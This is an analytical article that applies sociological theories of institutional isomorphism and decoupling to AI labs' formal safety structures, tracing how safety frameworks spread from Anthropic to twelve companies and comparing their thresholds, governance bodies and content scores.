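# Institutional isomorphism and decoupling in AI labs' formal safety structures

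## What formal safety structures are and why they may differ from practice

Formal safety structures are the written policies, teams, roles and oversight bodies through which an AI company commits to controlling the dangers of its own models. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other AI labs (companies that develop models at or near the limit of current capability) had built similar-looking sets of structures.

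Sociologists of organizations have tried to explain such resemblances since the 1970s, and two of their ideas are relevant to the labs. Institutional isomorphism is growing similarity among organizations that comes from shared expectations rather than efficiency. Decoupling occurs when an organization has a formal structure but its daily work doesn't follow it. Whether either idea describes AI labs is an open question, and it matters because outsiders can see the labs' formal structures far more easily than their daily work.

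### The structures at AI labs in late 2026

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on testing models for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do if they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the Korean internet company Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The longest-running example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its central table pairs levels of capability with safeguards. For example, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining its filters on dangerous requests, its controls on who is exempt from the filters, and its continual attempts to break its own defences. A separate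 column lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. The company also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether the benefits justify the risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 it became unclear whether the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to a head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams now hold responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber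 risk. The disagreement seems to be over whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

Some labs also make one person answerable for the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models in light of the risk assessments, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, receives reports of violations, and decides how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive together give final approval to each Risk Report. According to METR, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has given the chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe.

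An AI lab may have an internal review group between the people who test a model and the people who decide whether to release it. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several of its departments. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risk enough, and it can recommend approving a release, running further tests or strengthening protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group only advises, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

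A board committee or, in Anthropic's case, a trust sits at the top of the formal safety structure. OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and the committee oversees major model releases (OpenAI, 2025). *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) describes the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as independent of management and investors. They hold a special class of stock that has no economic value but gives them the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. According to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the trust can elect four directors and can stop company decisions. Since April 2026, the trust may also call for outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to the company's log of policy changes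 (Anthropic, 2026).

### Formal structure and practice

Everything in this inventory is formal structure, which consists of the offices, teams, positions, policies and procedures an organization has on paper. Practice is what people do day to day, including how they really make decisions. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, call formal structure a blueprint for activities and insist on distinguishing it sharply from the activities themselves.

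A school shows how formal structure can differ from practice. Its formal structure includes a curriculum, a timetable, certified teachers and a grade for every pupil, all of which a visitor could confirm from the office files in a morning. Those files are a poor guide to practice, such as how the mathematics teacher spends a lesson and what the teacher does about the children who still cannot divide fractions at the end of it. Even who decides what the school teaches is unclear. Meyer and Rowan observe that any number of parties, from governments to individual teachers, may say that they do.

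The same distinction applies to a lab, partly because its documents leave so much to judgement. Two companies could have review groups with identical charters, yet executives at one might reject every inconvenient recommendation while executives at the other accept them all. Similarly, Anthropic's officer is explicitly responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and a reader of the policy cannot tell whether those calls are strict or lenient.

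Formal powers can also shrink without anyone amending a document. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an October 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation and found that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The vacancy temporarily reduced the trust's majority to half the board, with three directors elected by the trust, three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

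A gap between structure and practice can result from slippage rather than bad faith. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these small lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know of them because the company reported them.

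A lab's practice can also be stricter than its written policy. In April 2026 Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it to. Sometimes a written category visibly takes effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the Astra model had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The designation obliges the company to apply stronger safeguards. The designation is public, but few outsiders have the access needed to judge the safeguards.

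### Legitimacy and the organizational field

A company may build a formal safety structure because it expects the structure to help. Sociologists add that a structure can also bring legitimacy, the general belief that an organization is proper and acceptable by the standards of those around it. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a No Smoking sign. An employer needs the sign to avoid charges of negligence, and in an extreme case to keep the state from closing the building, whether or not anybody enforces the rule. An employer who also wants clean air will put up the same sign, so the sign alone doesn't show whether the employer intends to enforce the rule.

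A lab's legitimacy depends on the standards of its organizational field, the set of organizations that deal with and watch one another. This field consists of the labs themselves, regulators, investors, evaluators and critics, each of which can grant or withhold something a lab needs.

Labs need a great deal of capital from investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking shareholders for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors do not necessarily welcome safety structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh a stated mission alongside returns. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that shareholders generally dislike the form because it shifts power to the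 board. It also cites experts who think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Kahn reports that critics complain the trust, combined with the extra voting shares reportedly planned for the founders, would leave public shareholders little say.

Legislators and regulators decide what AI labs are permitted to do. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of both. However, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions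 had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

Staff have scarce skills and know what happens inside a lab, and they can leave or speak out. Korbak, Wang and Balesni spoke out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because, they said, these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety. They alleged that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is one side of a dispute, but the choice of addressees shows that three people who knew the company well thought its formal bodies were worth appealing to.

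Outside evaluators offer a judgement that a lab cannot credibly make about itself. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. An evaluator's approval is credible only if the evaluator is free to withhold it, so Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. Journalists and independent critics rely on public trust. They publicized the dispute over the Preparedness team and the vacant seat on Anthropic's board, which readers could not have learned about from a safety framework.

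Labs also watch one another. Anthropic has said it hoped its framework would serve as an example for other companies, and its current version ties some commitments to what competitors do. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A lab that is legally required to have a framework may therefore be following a rule that labs helped to shape.

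### Two questions and a borrowed theory

How much a safety structure's existence shows about a lab's practice depends on why the labs' structures look alike. If a lab would publish a framework whether or not it intended to follow it, because the law requires one or every rival has one, an outsider can learn little from the framework's existence. An outsider could learn much more if only labs that meant to follow a framework would write one.

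In the founding paper on decoupling, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations often adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy and then keep them separate from daily work. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the founding paper on isomorphism, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell attributed the similarity of organizations within a field to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure, or roughly to power, imitation and shared professional standards.

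The theory comes from studies of schools, hospitals and established firms. Its fit to a handful of young, fast-growing companies has to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Meyer and Rowan had in mind very stable organizations, such as American school districts, which have near monopolies and almost automatic funding. AI labs compete hard and depend on investors' patience. They also rewrite their structures much more often than school districts do. Anthropic's framework, for example, went through nine numbered versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

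Meyer and Rowan expect formal structure and actual work to diverge mainly where output is hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect each car a carmaker produces, but they cannot so easily discredit a high school's graduates. A lab resembles both the carmaker and the school. Its customers find out quickly whether a model writes working code, but when no catastrophe happens, it is hard to tell whether the safety team prevented one or whether one was never likely. This reasoning suggests that a lab would control its commercial work tightly and its safety work much more loosely.

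The small number of cases is a further difficulty. Sociologists of education can compare thousands of schools, but METR's survey found twelve companies with a safety framework, and the oldest framework is barely three years old. Statistical comparison is therefore of little use, and any assessment depends heavily on what particular labs did when following a structure would have meant giving something up.

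## Isomorphism: why organizations in one field come to look alike

In the early 1980s, when most researchers wanted to explain why organizations differ, DiMaggio and Powell asked why so many are alike. The title of their paper, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, alludes to the German sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that competition was spreading bureaucracy through the modern world until it confined people like an iron cage. DiMaggio and Powell agreed that organizations kept growing more bureaucratic, but they thought the state and the professions had replaced the market as the driving force. They also argued that, paradoxically, once organizations form a field, managers who try rationally to change their own organizations make all of them more similar.

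DiMaggio and Powell took their definition of isomorphism from the ecologist Amos Hawley, who described it as a process that forces one member of a population to resemble others facing the same conditions. To establish isomorphism, an observer needs evidence that organizations have become more alike, not just that they are alike now, and some reason to think that pressure caused the change. Hawley's definition also covers features that spread because they make organizations more efficient. *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage* (Heugens and Lander, 2007) calls this competitive isomorphism, as distinct from the institutional kind.

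### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

Coercive pressure comes from the organizations that an organization depends on and from the expectations of the wider society. The clearest example is law, as when manufacturers install pollution controls to comply with environmental regulations. The pressure can also be informal. DiMaggio and Powell cite neighbourhood groups that believed in participatory democracy but developed hierarchies to win support from hierarchical donor organizations.

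Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what will work tend to copy an organization that seems to be doing well. In one of the article's examples, a public television station followed consultants' advice and reorganized itself into divisions like a large company. Its executives doubted that the new structure, which duplicated some services, was more efficient. They went ahead because they expected corporate sponsors and partners to take the change as a sign that the station was becoming businesslike.

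Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained in similar university programmes and belong to the same professional networks carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next. Employers reinforce this by hiring and promoting similar people. DiMaggio and Powell cite research on school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose backgrounds and outlooks were so alike that nobody could predict which of them would advance further.

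DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that the three types are analytic distinctions and that real cases often mix them. The television station copied a corporate model, which makes the case mimetic, but it did so to please companies whose money it wanted, which sounds coercive. An AI lab could likewise appoint a safety officer because a law requires one, because a rival has one, because its researchers think any responsible lab should have one, or for all three reasons at once.

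DiMaggio and Powell proposed a dozen hypotheses about when organizations grow more alike. An organization that depends heavily on another should come to resemble it, and a whole field should be more uniform if its support comes from one source or a few similar ones. An organization that is unsure which means lead to which ends should tend to model itself on others it believes are successful. Ambiguous goals should have the same effect, partly because an organization that cannot show results has to rely on appearing legitimate. Hiring by academic credentials should also make organizations more alike, and a field should converge faster when there are fewer models to copy.

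AI labs meet most of these conditions. They depend on investors, their safety work is hard to judge, and people disagree about how safe is safe enough. In the autumn of 2023, a company writing its own safety framework had few examples to follow besides Anthropic's. The theory therefore predicts that the labs' safety structures will converge quickly, though other theories predict this too.

### Other reasons for similarity

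Population ecologists, who study organizations much as biologists study species, explain the similarity among organizations by competitive selection. Organizations with unsuitable forms fail, and the survivors look alike even if no manager copied anyone or cared about legitimacy. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that this happens where competition is free and open.

Organizations with the same problem may also find the same good solution separately, as two towns that have never heard of each other might both build a bridge at the narrowest point of a river. *The standardization of organizational forms as a cropping-up process* calls this "cropping up", meaning that the same form appears at the same time in organizations that have no contact with one another and no common source.

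Different evidence would support each explanation. If selection is at work, organizations that lack the structure should shrink or close more often than those that have it. Selection has had little time to operate among AI labs because safety frameworks are so recent. If organizations found the solution independently, the ones with the worst problem should adopt it first, regardless of which organizations they are close to. Their versions should also differ in details that don't affect how well the structure works.

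Organizations that share an unusual term or an arbitrary number probably didn't arrive at it separately. But copying alone doesn't prove that any of them was seeking legitimacy. Better evidence would be organizations adopting a structure when they lack the problem it solves, or keeping it after they learn that it doesn't work.

Copying can be sensible. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, point out that designing a structure from scratch is expensive and that adopting an unsuitable one can hurt performance, so it is efficient to see what a structure does for similar organizations before deciding. They also argue that dependence on resources already explains why organizations in similar environments look alike, so institutional theory adds little there. A charity may write the annual report its main funder demands without anyone on staff thinking that annual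 reports are a good idea. This objection applies mostly to coercive pressure, where fear of losing money or breaking the law is often enough to explain what an organization does.

### Early and late adopters of civil service reform

The best-known attempt to separate efficiency from legitimacy is an earlier study by Tolbert and Zucker, published in 1983. They examined how American cities replaced patronage, under which politicians gave city jobs to their supporters, with civil service rules that required hiring on merit, using data from 1880 to 1935. The reform spread quickly where states required it, as New York, Massachusetts and Ohio did. In other states it spread gradually, and cities' reasons for adopting it seemed to change over time.

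Among cities that were free to choose, early adopters of civil service rules tended to be larger and to have a larger middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by low proportions of manufacturing workers and illiterate residents. They took these traits as signs that a city had practical problems that the rules could solve. After about 1915, the traits no longer predicted which cities would adopt the rules. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then people expected a proper city government to have a civil service system, so cities adopted one whether or not they had the original problems.

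The design is ingenious because it infers motives without relying on what city officials said about them. But the conclusion about late adopters rests on the failure of city traits to predict when those cities adopted. A growing desire for legitimacy would produce that pattern, and so would any other cause of adoption that Tolbert and Zucker didn't measure.

In *Civil Service Adoption in America*, Anzia and Trounstine (2024) identified city employees as a plausible candidate for such a cause. Civil service rules protected employees from being fired when a new mayor wanted their jobs for supporters, so they had a strong interest in the reform. Using data on more than 1,000 municipal governments, Anzia and Trounstine showed that cities with early firefighters' organizations were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. They controlled for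 the population traits that earlier researchers had stressed and also compared each city with itself over time. In Salem, Oregon, firefighters dropped leaflets across the city in 1932 to promote a civil service ordinance. Anzia and Trounstine say that their data make it hard to isolate a single cause, and they present employee pressure as one of several routes to reform.

Their explanation rests on interests and political strength, and it would hold even if nobody had seen civil service as the mark of a proper city. A defender of DiMaggio and Powell could fairly reply that firefighters' efforts to control the conditions of their work are an example of normative pressure, since the 1983 article describes professionalization in much the same terms. But this stretches the category to cover ordinary bargaining over job security.

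Kennedy and Fiss (2009) challenged the two-stage account in a study of how American hospitals took up total quality management, a set of methods for improving an organization's work. According to Boxenbaum and Jonsson's (2017) review, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Kennedy and Fiss found that early and late adopters alike expected to gain both efficiency and legitimacy. If that holds generally, when an organization adopted a structure is a poor guide to its motives. An AI lab that published a safety framework late may have been sincere about it, and one that published early may have wanted legitimacy as well as safety.

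### The size of the effect

In a 2007 working paper, Heugens and Lander conducted a meta-analysis, statistically combining 234 effect sizes from 51 quantitative studies. They measured the link between each pressure and similarity as a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They also separated similarity in what organizations do, such as the policies they adopt, from similarity in how they are organized.

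| Pressure | Effect sizes | Average correlation with similarity | With similar policies | With similar structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | .07 | .16 | .02 |
| Mimetic | 89 | .09 | .09 | .09 |
| Normative | 39 | .10 | .11 | .07 |

All three averages are above zero by more than chance would explain, but they are tiny. A correlation of .10 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation between cases. The results for coercive and normative pressure also varied so much between settings that the relationship was probably negative in some of them, while the mimetic results were small but consistent. The published version, *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)* (Heugens and Lander, 2009), concluded that social structure has a weak influence on organizations.

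The contrast between policies and structures suggests that AI labs' safety frameworks, which are policies, may spread for different reasons than their board committees, which are structures. But the evidence on structures is thin, with only 14 effect sizes for coercive pressure and fewer for the other pressures.

The working paper also offers evidence on whether copying is a form of learning. If it is, managers should mostly imitate practices that have worked well for others. Heugens and Lander found almost no link between that kind of imitation and similar policies across organizations, although that result rests on only ten effect sizes. The link was stronger, about .08, for imitating whatever many other organizations were doing. This fits a desire to conform, but it doesn't rule out learning, since a manager with little information might reasonably assume that a common practice is common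 for a reason.

In the published version of their study, Heugens and Lander found that organizations that conformed did better in substance as well as in reputation. If conformity improves performance, competition will favour it too, and a field could become uniform through legitimacy and market selection at once. This makes the two explanations harder to separate.

The studies behind these averages focus mostly on imitation. In a 1999 review, Mizruchi and Fein found 26 articles that tried to measure DiMaggio and Powell's pressures, but only two measured all three, and researchers had favoured the mimetic mechanism. Mizruchi and Fein thought one reason was that explanations based on power had gone out of fashion among North American social scientists. Boxenbaum and Jonsson add that imitation is probably easier to study with popular quantitative methods. The imbalance can lead to wrong conclusions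 as well as gaps. If ten companies all created the same compliance office in the year a new law took effect, a researcher with data on the companies but not the law would conclude that they had copied one another.

### Similar in what respect?

DiMaggio and Powell never said exactly what should become similar. They wrote that isomorphism would show up as less variance "around some central dimension", and left later researchers to pick the dimension. Boxenbaum and Jonsson argue that, because of this ambiguity, three decades of research haven't settled how well the evidence supports the claim that organizations grow alike. If organizations differ in one respect, a supporter can always look for another in which they agree. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that the claim needs more work before anyone could show it to be false.

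The reviewed findings depend on where researchers looked. Studies of American schools found more similarity in the upper levels of administration than in the levels closer to teaching. Kraatz and Zajac (1996) found that American colleges' programmes became less alike as the field matured, apparently because colleges competing for students needed to stand out. Levitt and Nass (1989) compared college textbooks and found more uniformity in physics than in sociology. Institutional pressure in a mature discipline could explain the uniformity in physics, but physicists also agree more about what is true, which would make their textbooks similar without any pressure to conform.

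Even with the dimension fixed, the choice of measure matters. *Escape from the iron cage?* (Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, 2009), a study of public organizations in the United Kingdom, distinguishes compliance (changing in the direction of the pressure) from convergence (becoming more alike). It found a high degree of compliance but much less convergence in the same organizations. For example, if a government presses councils to consult residents more often, one council might go from two consultations a year to four, and another from ten to twelve. Both would have complied, but the gap between them would still be eight.

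In *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, Beckert (2010) objects that researchers in this tradition have concentrated on convergence and overlooked cases in which institutions diverge. A comparison of AI labs could easily have the same bias, because common headings in their safety frameworks stand out. A fair test would specify in advance whether it compares the topics that frameworks cover, the capability levels at which they require safeguards, or the safeguards themselves. Labs could converge on the topics while their safeguards diverge.

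## Why labs' safety frameworks look alike, and how alike they are

Anthropic was the only company with a safety framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. The order in which they adopted frameworks, and the events just before each adoption, give some evidence about which of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures was at work. The texts of the frameworks give more evidence, because a company that borrowed from a rival would probably write a different document from one that solved the problem alone.

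### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, during a debate about whether the world should pause AI development. According to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), supporters thought the policies could achieve many of a pause's goals and were more politically feasible. The main part of a policy would be a list of "if, then" statements. If tests found a listed capability in a model, the company would stop capabilities research and work only on safety and security until it could control such models. Companies would write the policies voluntarily, ideally with advice from an outside evaluator.

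Anthropic published the first framework that September. No law required it to, and no rival had a policy it could imitate, so normative pressure is the closest fit. An evaluator proposed a standard of good practice, and a company that describes itself as safety-focused adopted it.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both adopted the same basic procedure but chose their own vocabulary. Anthropic used the terms Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards, OpenAI used High and Critical capability, and Google DeepMind used Critical Capability Levels. Imitation under uncertainty would explain this step, since nobody knew what would work and Anthropic had supplied an example. Normative pressure explains it about as well, because METR has worked with all three companies on trial assessments of severe risks. Only "cropping up", or independent emergence, clearly fails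 as an explanation, since these companies had contact and a common source.

On May 21, 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would explain how the company measures risks, which severe risks it considers intolerable and how it will keep risks below its thresholds. If a company could not do this, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later, and the UK government added new names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on February 7, 2025.

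METR had only three frameworks to compare in August 2024. On February 8, 2025, two days before the French summit opened, it published a list that also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati technology company G42. By December 2025, METR had added Cohere, Magic, Naver and NVIDIA, bringing the total to twelve.

The total was still twelve in September 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks. Zhu started from the companies that published after the Seoul summit, so the count could miss a newcomer that wrote its first framework only to comply with a law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five established companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

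### Requests before laws

A legal duty can't explain why most of the twelve companies first wrote a framework, because at least eight had published one by February 2025, before any law required it. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 was signed on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.

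The text of the California law supports GovAI's observation that legislators built on the companies' frameworks. In a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, the legislators wrote that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". They complained that not every developer reported consistently and sufficiently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with international rules, found that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed to gain traction, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the California law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to check their claims.

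None of this rules out coercive pressure, because DiMaggio and Powell's definition includes informal demands. Sixteen companies had made a public promise to two governments, with a deadline, and several frameworks appeared just before it. Some people at Seoul also expected laws to follow. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio said regulatory measures would have to accompany them. A company that expects a law may comply early, or publish its own version in the hope that legislators will copy it.

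Some companies broke the promise, which shows how weak the pressure was. Of the sixteen original signatories, ten had published a framework by December 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published nothing that METR counted. Mistral is based in France, so it should have been among the first to publish if anticipation of European law had been the main motive. Its inaction counts against that explanation, though a single company is a poor test.

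Even companies that published a framework didn't necessarily do what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on February 19 that most signatories had failed to meet every part of the commitment. It named Meta and xAI among them, although both had been on METR's list eleven days earlier.

It is hard to say how many frameworks would exist without the Seoul commitments. Companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning a framework had the least reason to refuse. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. The deadline probably affected when companies published more than whether they did, but the promise may have been decisive for a company like Cohere, which had less obvious need for a framework.

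Chinese companies are a useful comparison because they build highly capable models but answer to different authorities. Three of them, Zhipu AI, 01.AI and Minimax, signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a framework by December 2025. According to the World Internet Conference's report, many Chinese companies did sign a separate safety commitment that a Chinese industry alliance organized, and Huawei, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud published papers on the security of their systems. If capable models were enough to produce safety frameworks, we would expect some of these companies to have written one. Frameworks seem to have spread mainly among companies that deal with the same governments, evaluators and critics.

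Government requests have since become more specific. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House on dates for creating internal safety teams, hiring outside auditors and holding board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If all six companies keep to this voluntary agreement, the resulting similarity in their safety structures will be unusually easy to trace to it.

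### Shared templates and shared people

A company writing a safety framework can draw on existing frameworks and outside guidance. METR's *Published company policies* links to the existing documents and to two example drafts, one for companies whose models are not at the frontier. METR says its drafts are illustrative rather than recommendations, and it offers to help labs that are considering a policy. Zhu notes that the UK government also set out the safety processes that frameworks should contain.

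The labs have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. When the Seoul commitments were announced, its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the forum would work with industry, government and scientists to put them into practice. The forum later published a brief that lists the components of a safety framework. A company could use such a brief to learn what its peers consider normal, which is how DiMaggio and Powell expected trade and professional associations to work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight.

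People move between policy work and the labs. In 2024, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar welcomed the Seoul commitments as president of the Carnegie Endowment. He later co-wrote the report on the California law with Ziosi and others, and he now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on that report, is now at OpenAI. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, lists industry reviewers from eight of the twelve companies with frameworks.

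These connections show how common standards could spread, but they don't show that a particular person or template changed what a company wrote. Showing that would require drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the frameworks. Cuéllar and Ball moved after most of the frameworks existed, so their moves can't explain how the frameworks first spread.

The network makes the three pressures hard to separate. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety. If METR's staff persuade a regulator that a practice is sound and the regulator then requires it, the labs face coercive pressure that began as a professional opinion.

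The idea most likely came from evaluators and spread to OpenAI and Google DeepMind through some mixture of imitation and shared professional standards. The Seoul deadline then brought in a larger group of companies, which could draw on published examples. Laws came last and mostly affected companies that already had frameworks. The laws' effect is clearest where a company has written a new document to comply, as Anthropic did with a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California.

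### The same headings

METR's list of nine common elements is the simplest measure of how similar the frameworks are. It shows which elements each company's policy contained in December 2025.

| Element | Companies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights | 11 |
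| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

METR checked 12 companies for nine elements each and found 89 of the possible 108, or 82 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine, while Cohere had four.

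This measure exaggerates the resemblance. METR first compiled its list of common elements in 2024 from three frameworks, so the list favours features that the earliest adopters shared. A framework organized around something different would score low, but its unusual features would not appear in the table. Two of the elements that all twelve companies include, accountability and a process for updates, would fit in almost any corporate policy. Fewer companies include the elements that could interrupt their work.

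By December 2025, ten of the original signatories of the Seoul commitments had published safety frameworks. All ten had promised at Seoul that in extreme circumstances they would not develop or deploy a model. Yet METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, and no conditions for halting deployment in Cohere's.

### Different commitments

Labs can also use the same heading for very different commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared what three labs said about cyberattacks.

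| Company and version | When a model crosses the threshold | What the threshold measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Harm |
| OpenAI's High level, April 2025 | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
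| OpenAI's Critical level, April 2025 | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability |

METR's survey lists cyber operations among the dangers covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. In that version, Anthropic discussed them but wrote that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0. A reader who checked only for the heading would have found Anthropic and OpenAI alike in 2025, although only OpenAI had defined a level at which it had to act.

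The remaining difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could affect decisions. OpenAI assesses what a model can do, while Google DeepMind assesses how much harm it would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, a model that can automate a kind of attack criminals already carry out cheaply by other means might have the capability that concerns OpenAI but add too little harm to concern Google DeepMind.

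The labs' thresholds are more alike for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, and G42 refers to someone with only introductory experience in biology. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind again uses a world without generative AI. Even here, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) concludes that companies differ substantially in how they turn thresholds into tests.

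Accountability is another heading that covers several arrangements. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five frameworks and finds that some companies make one person responsible for managing risk while others rely on a group. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, Microsoft uses executive officers, and Google has an AGI Safety Council. These differences may be sensible, since Anthropic's main product is its AI models, while Google and Microsoft develop theirs inside much larger businesses with existing chains of command.

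The differences in thresholds are harder to justify this way, since the danger from a model doesn't depend on how its developer is organized. They also persisted after governments had tried to reduce them. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues still described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and difficult to compare.

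### How much the frameworks contain

In 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored the content of twelve frameworks, not just their headings, against 65 weighted criteria. Zhu calls the study the most thorough assessment to date. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. SaferAI adapted them from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

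Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Many expected features were missing or vague, and SaferAI concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments.

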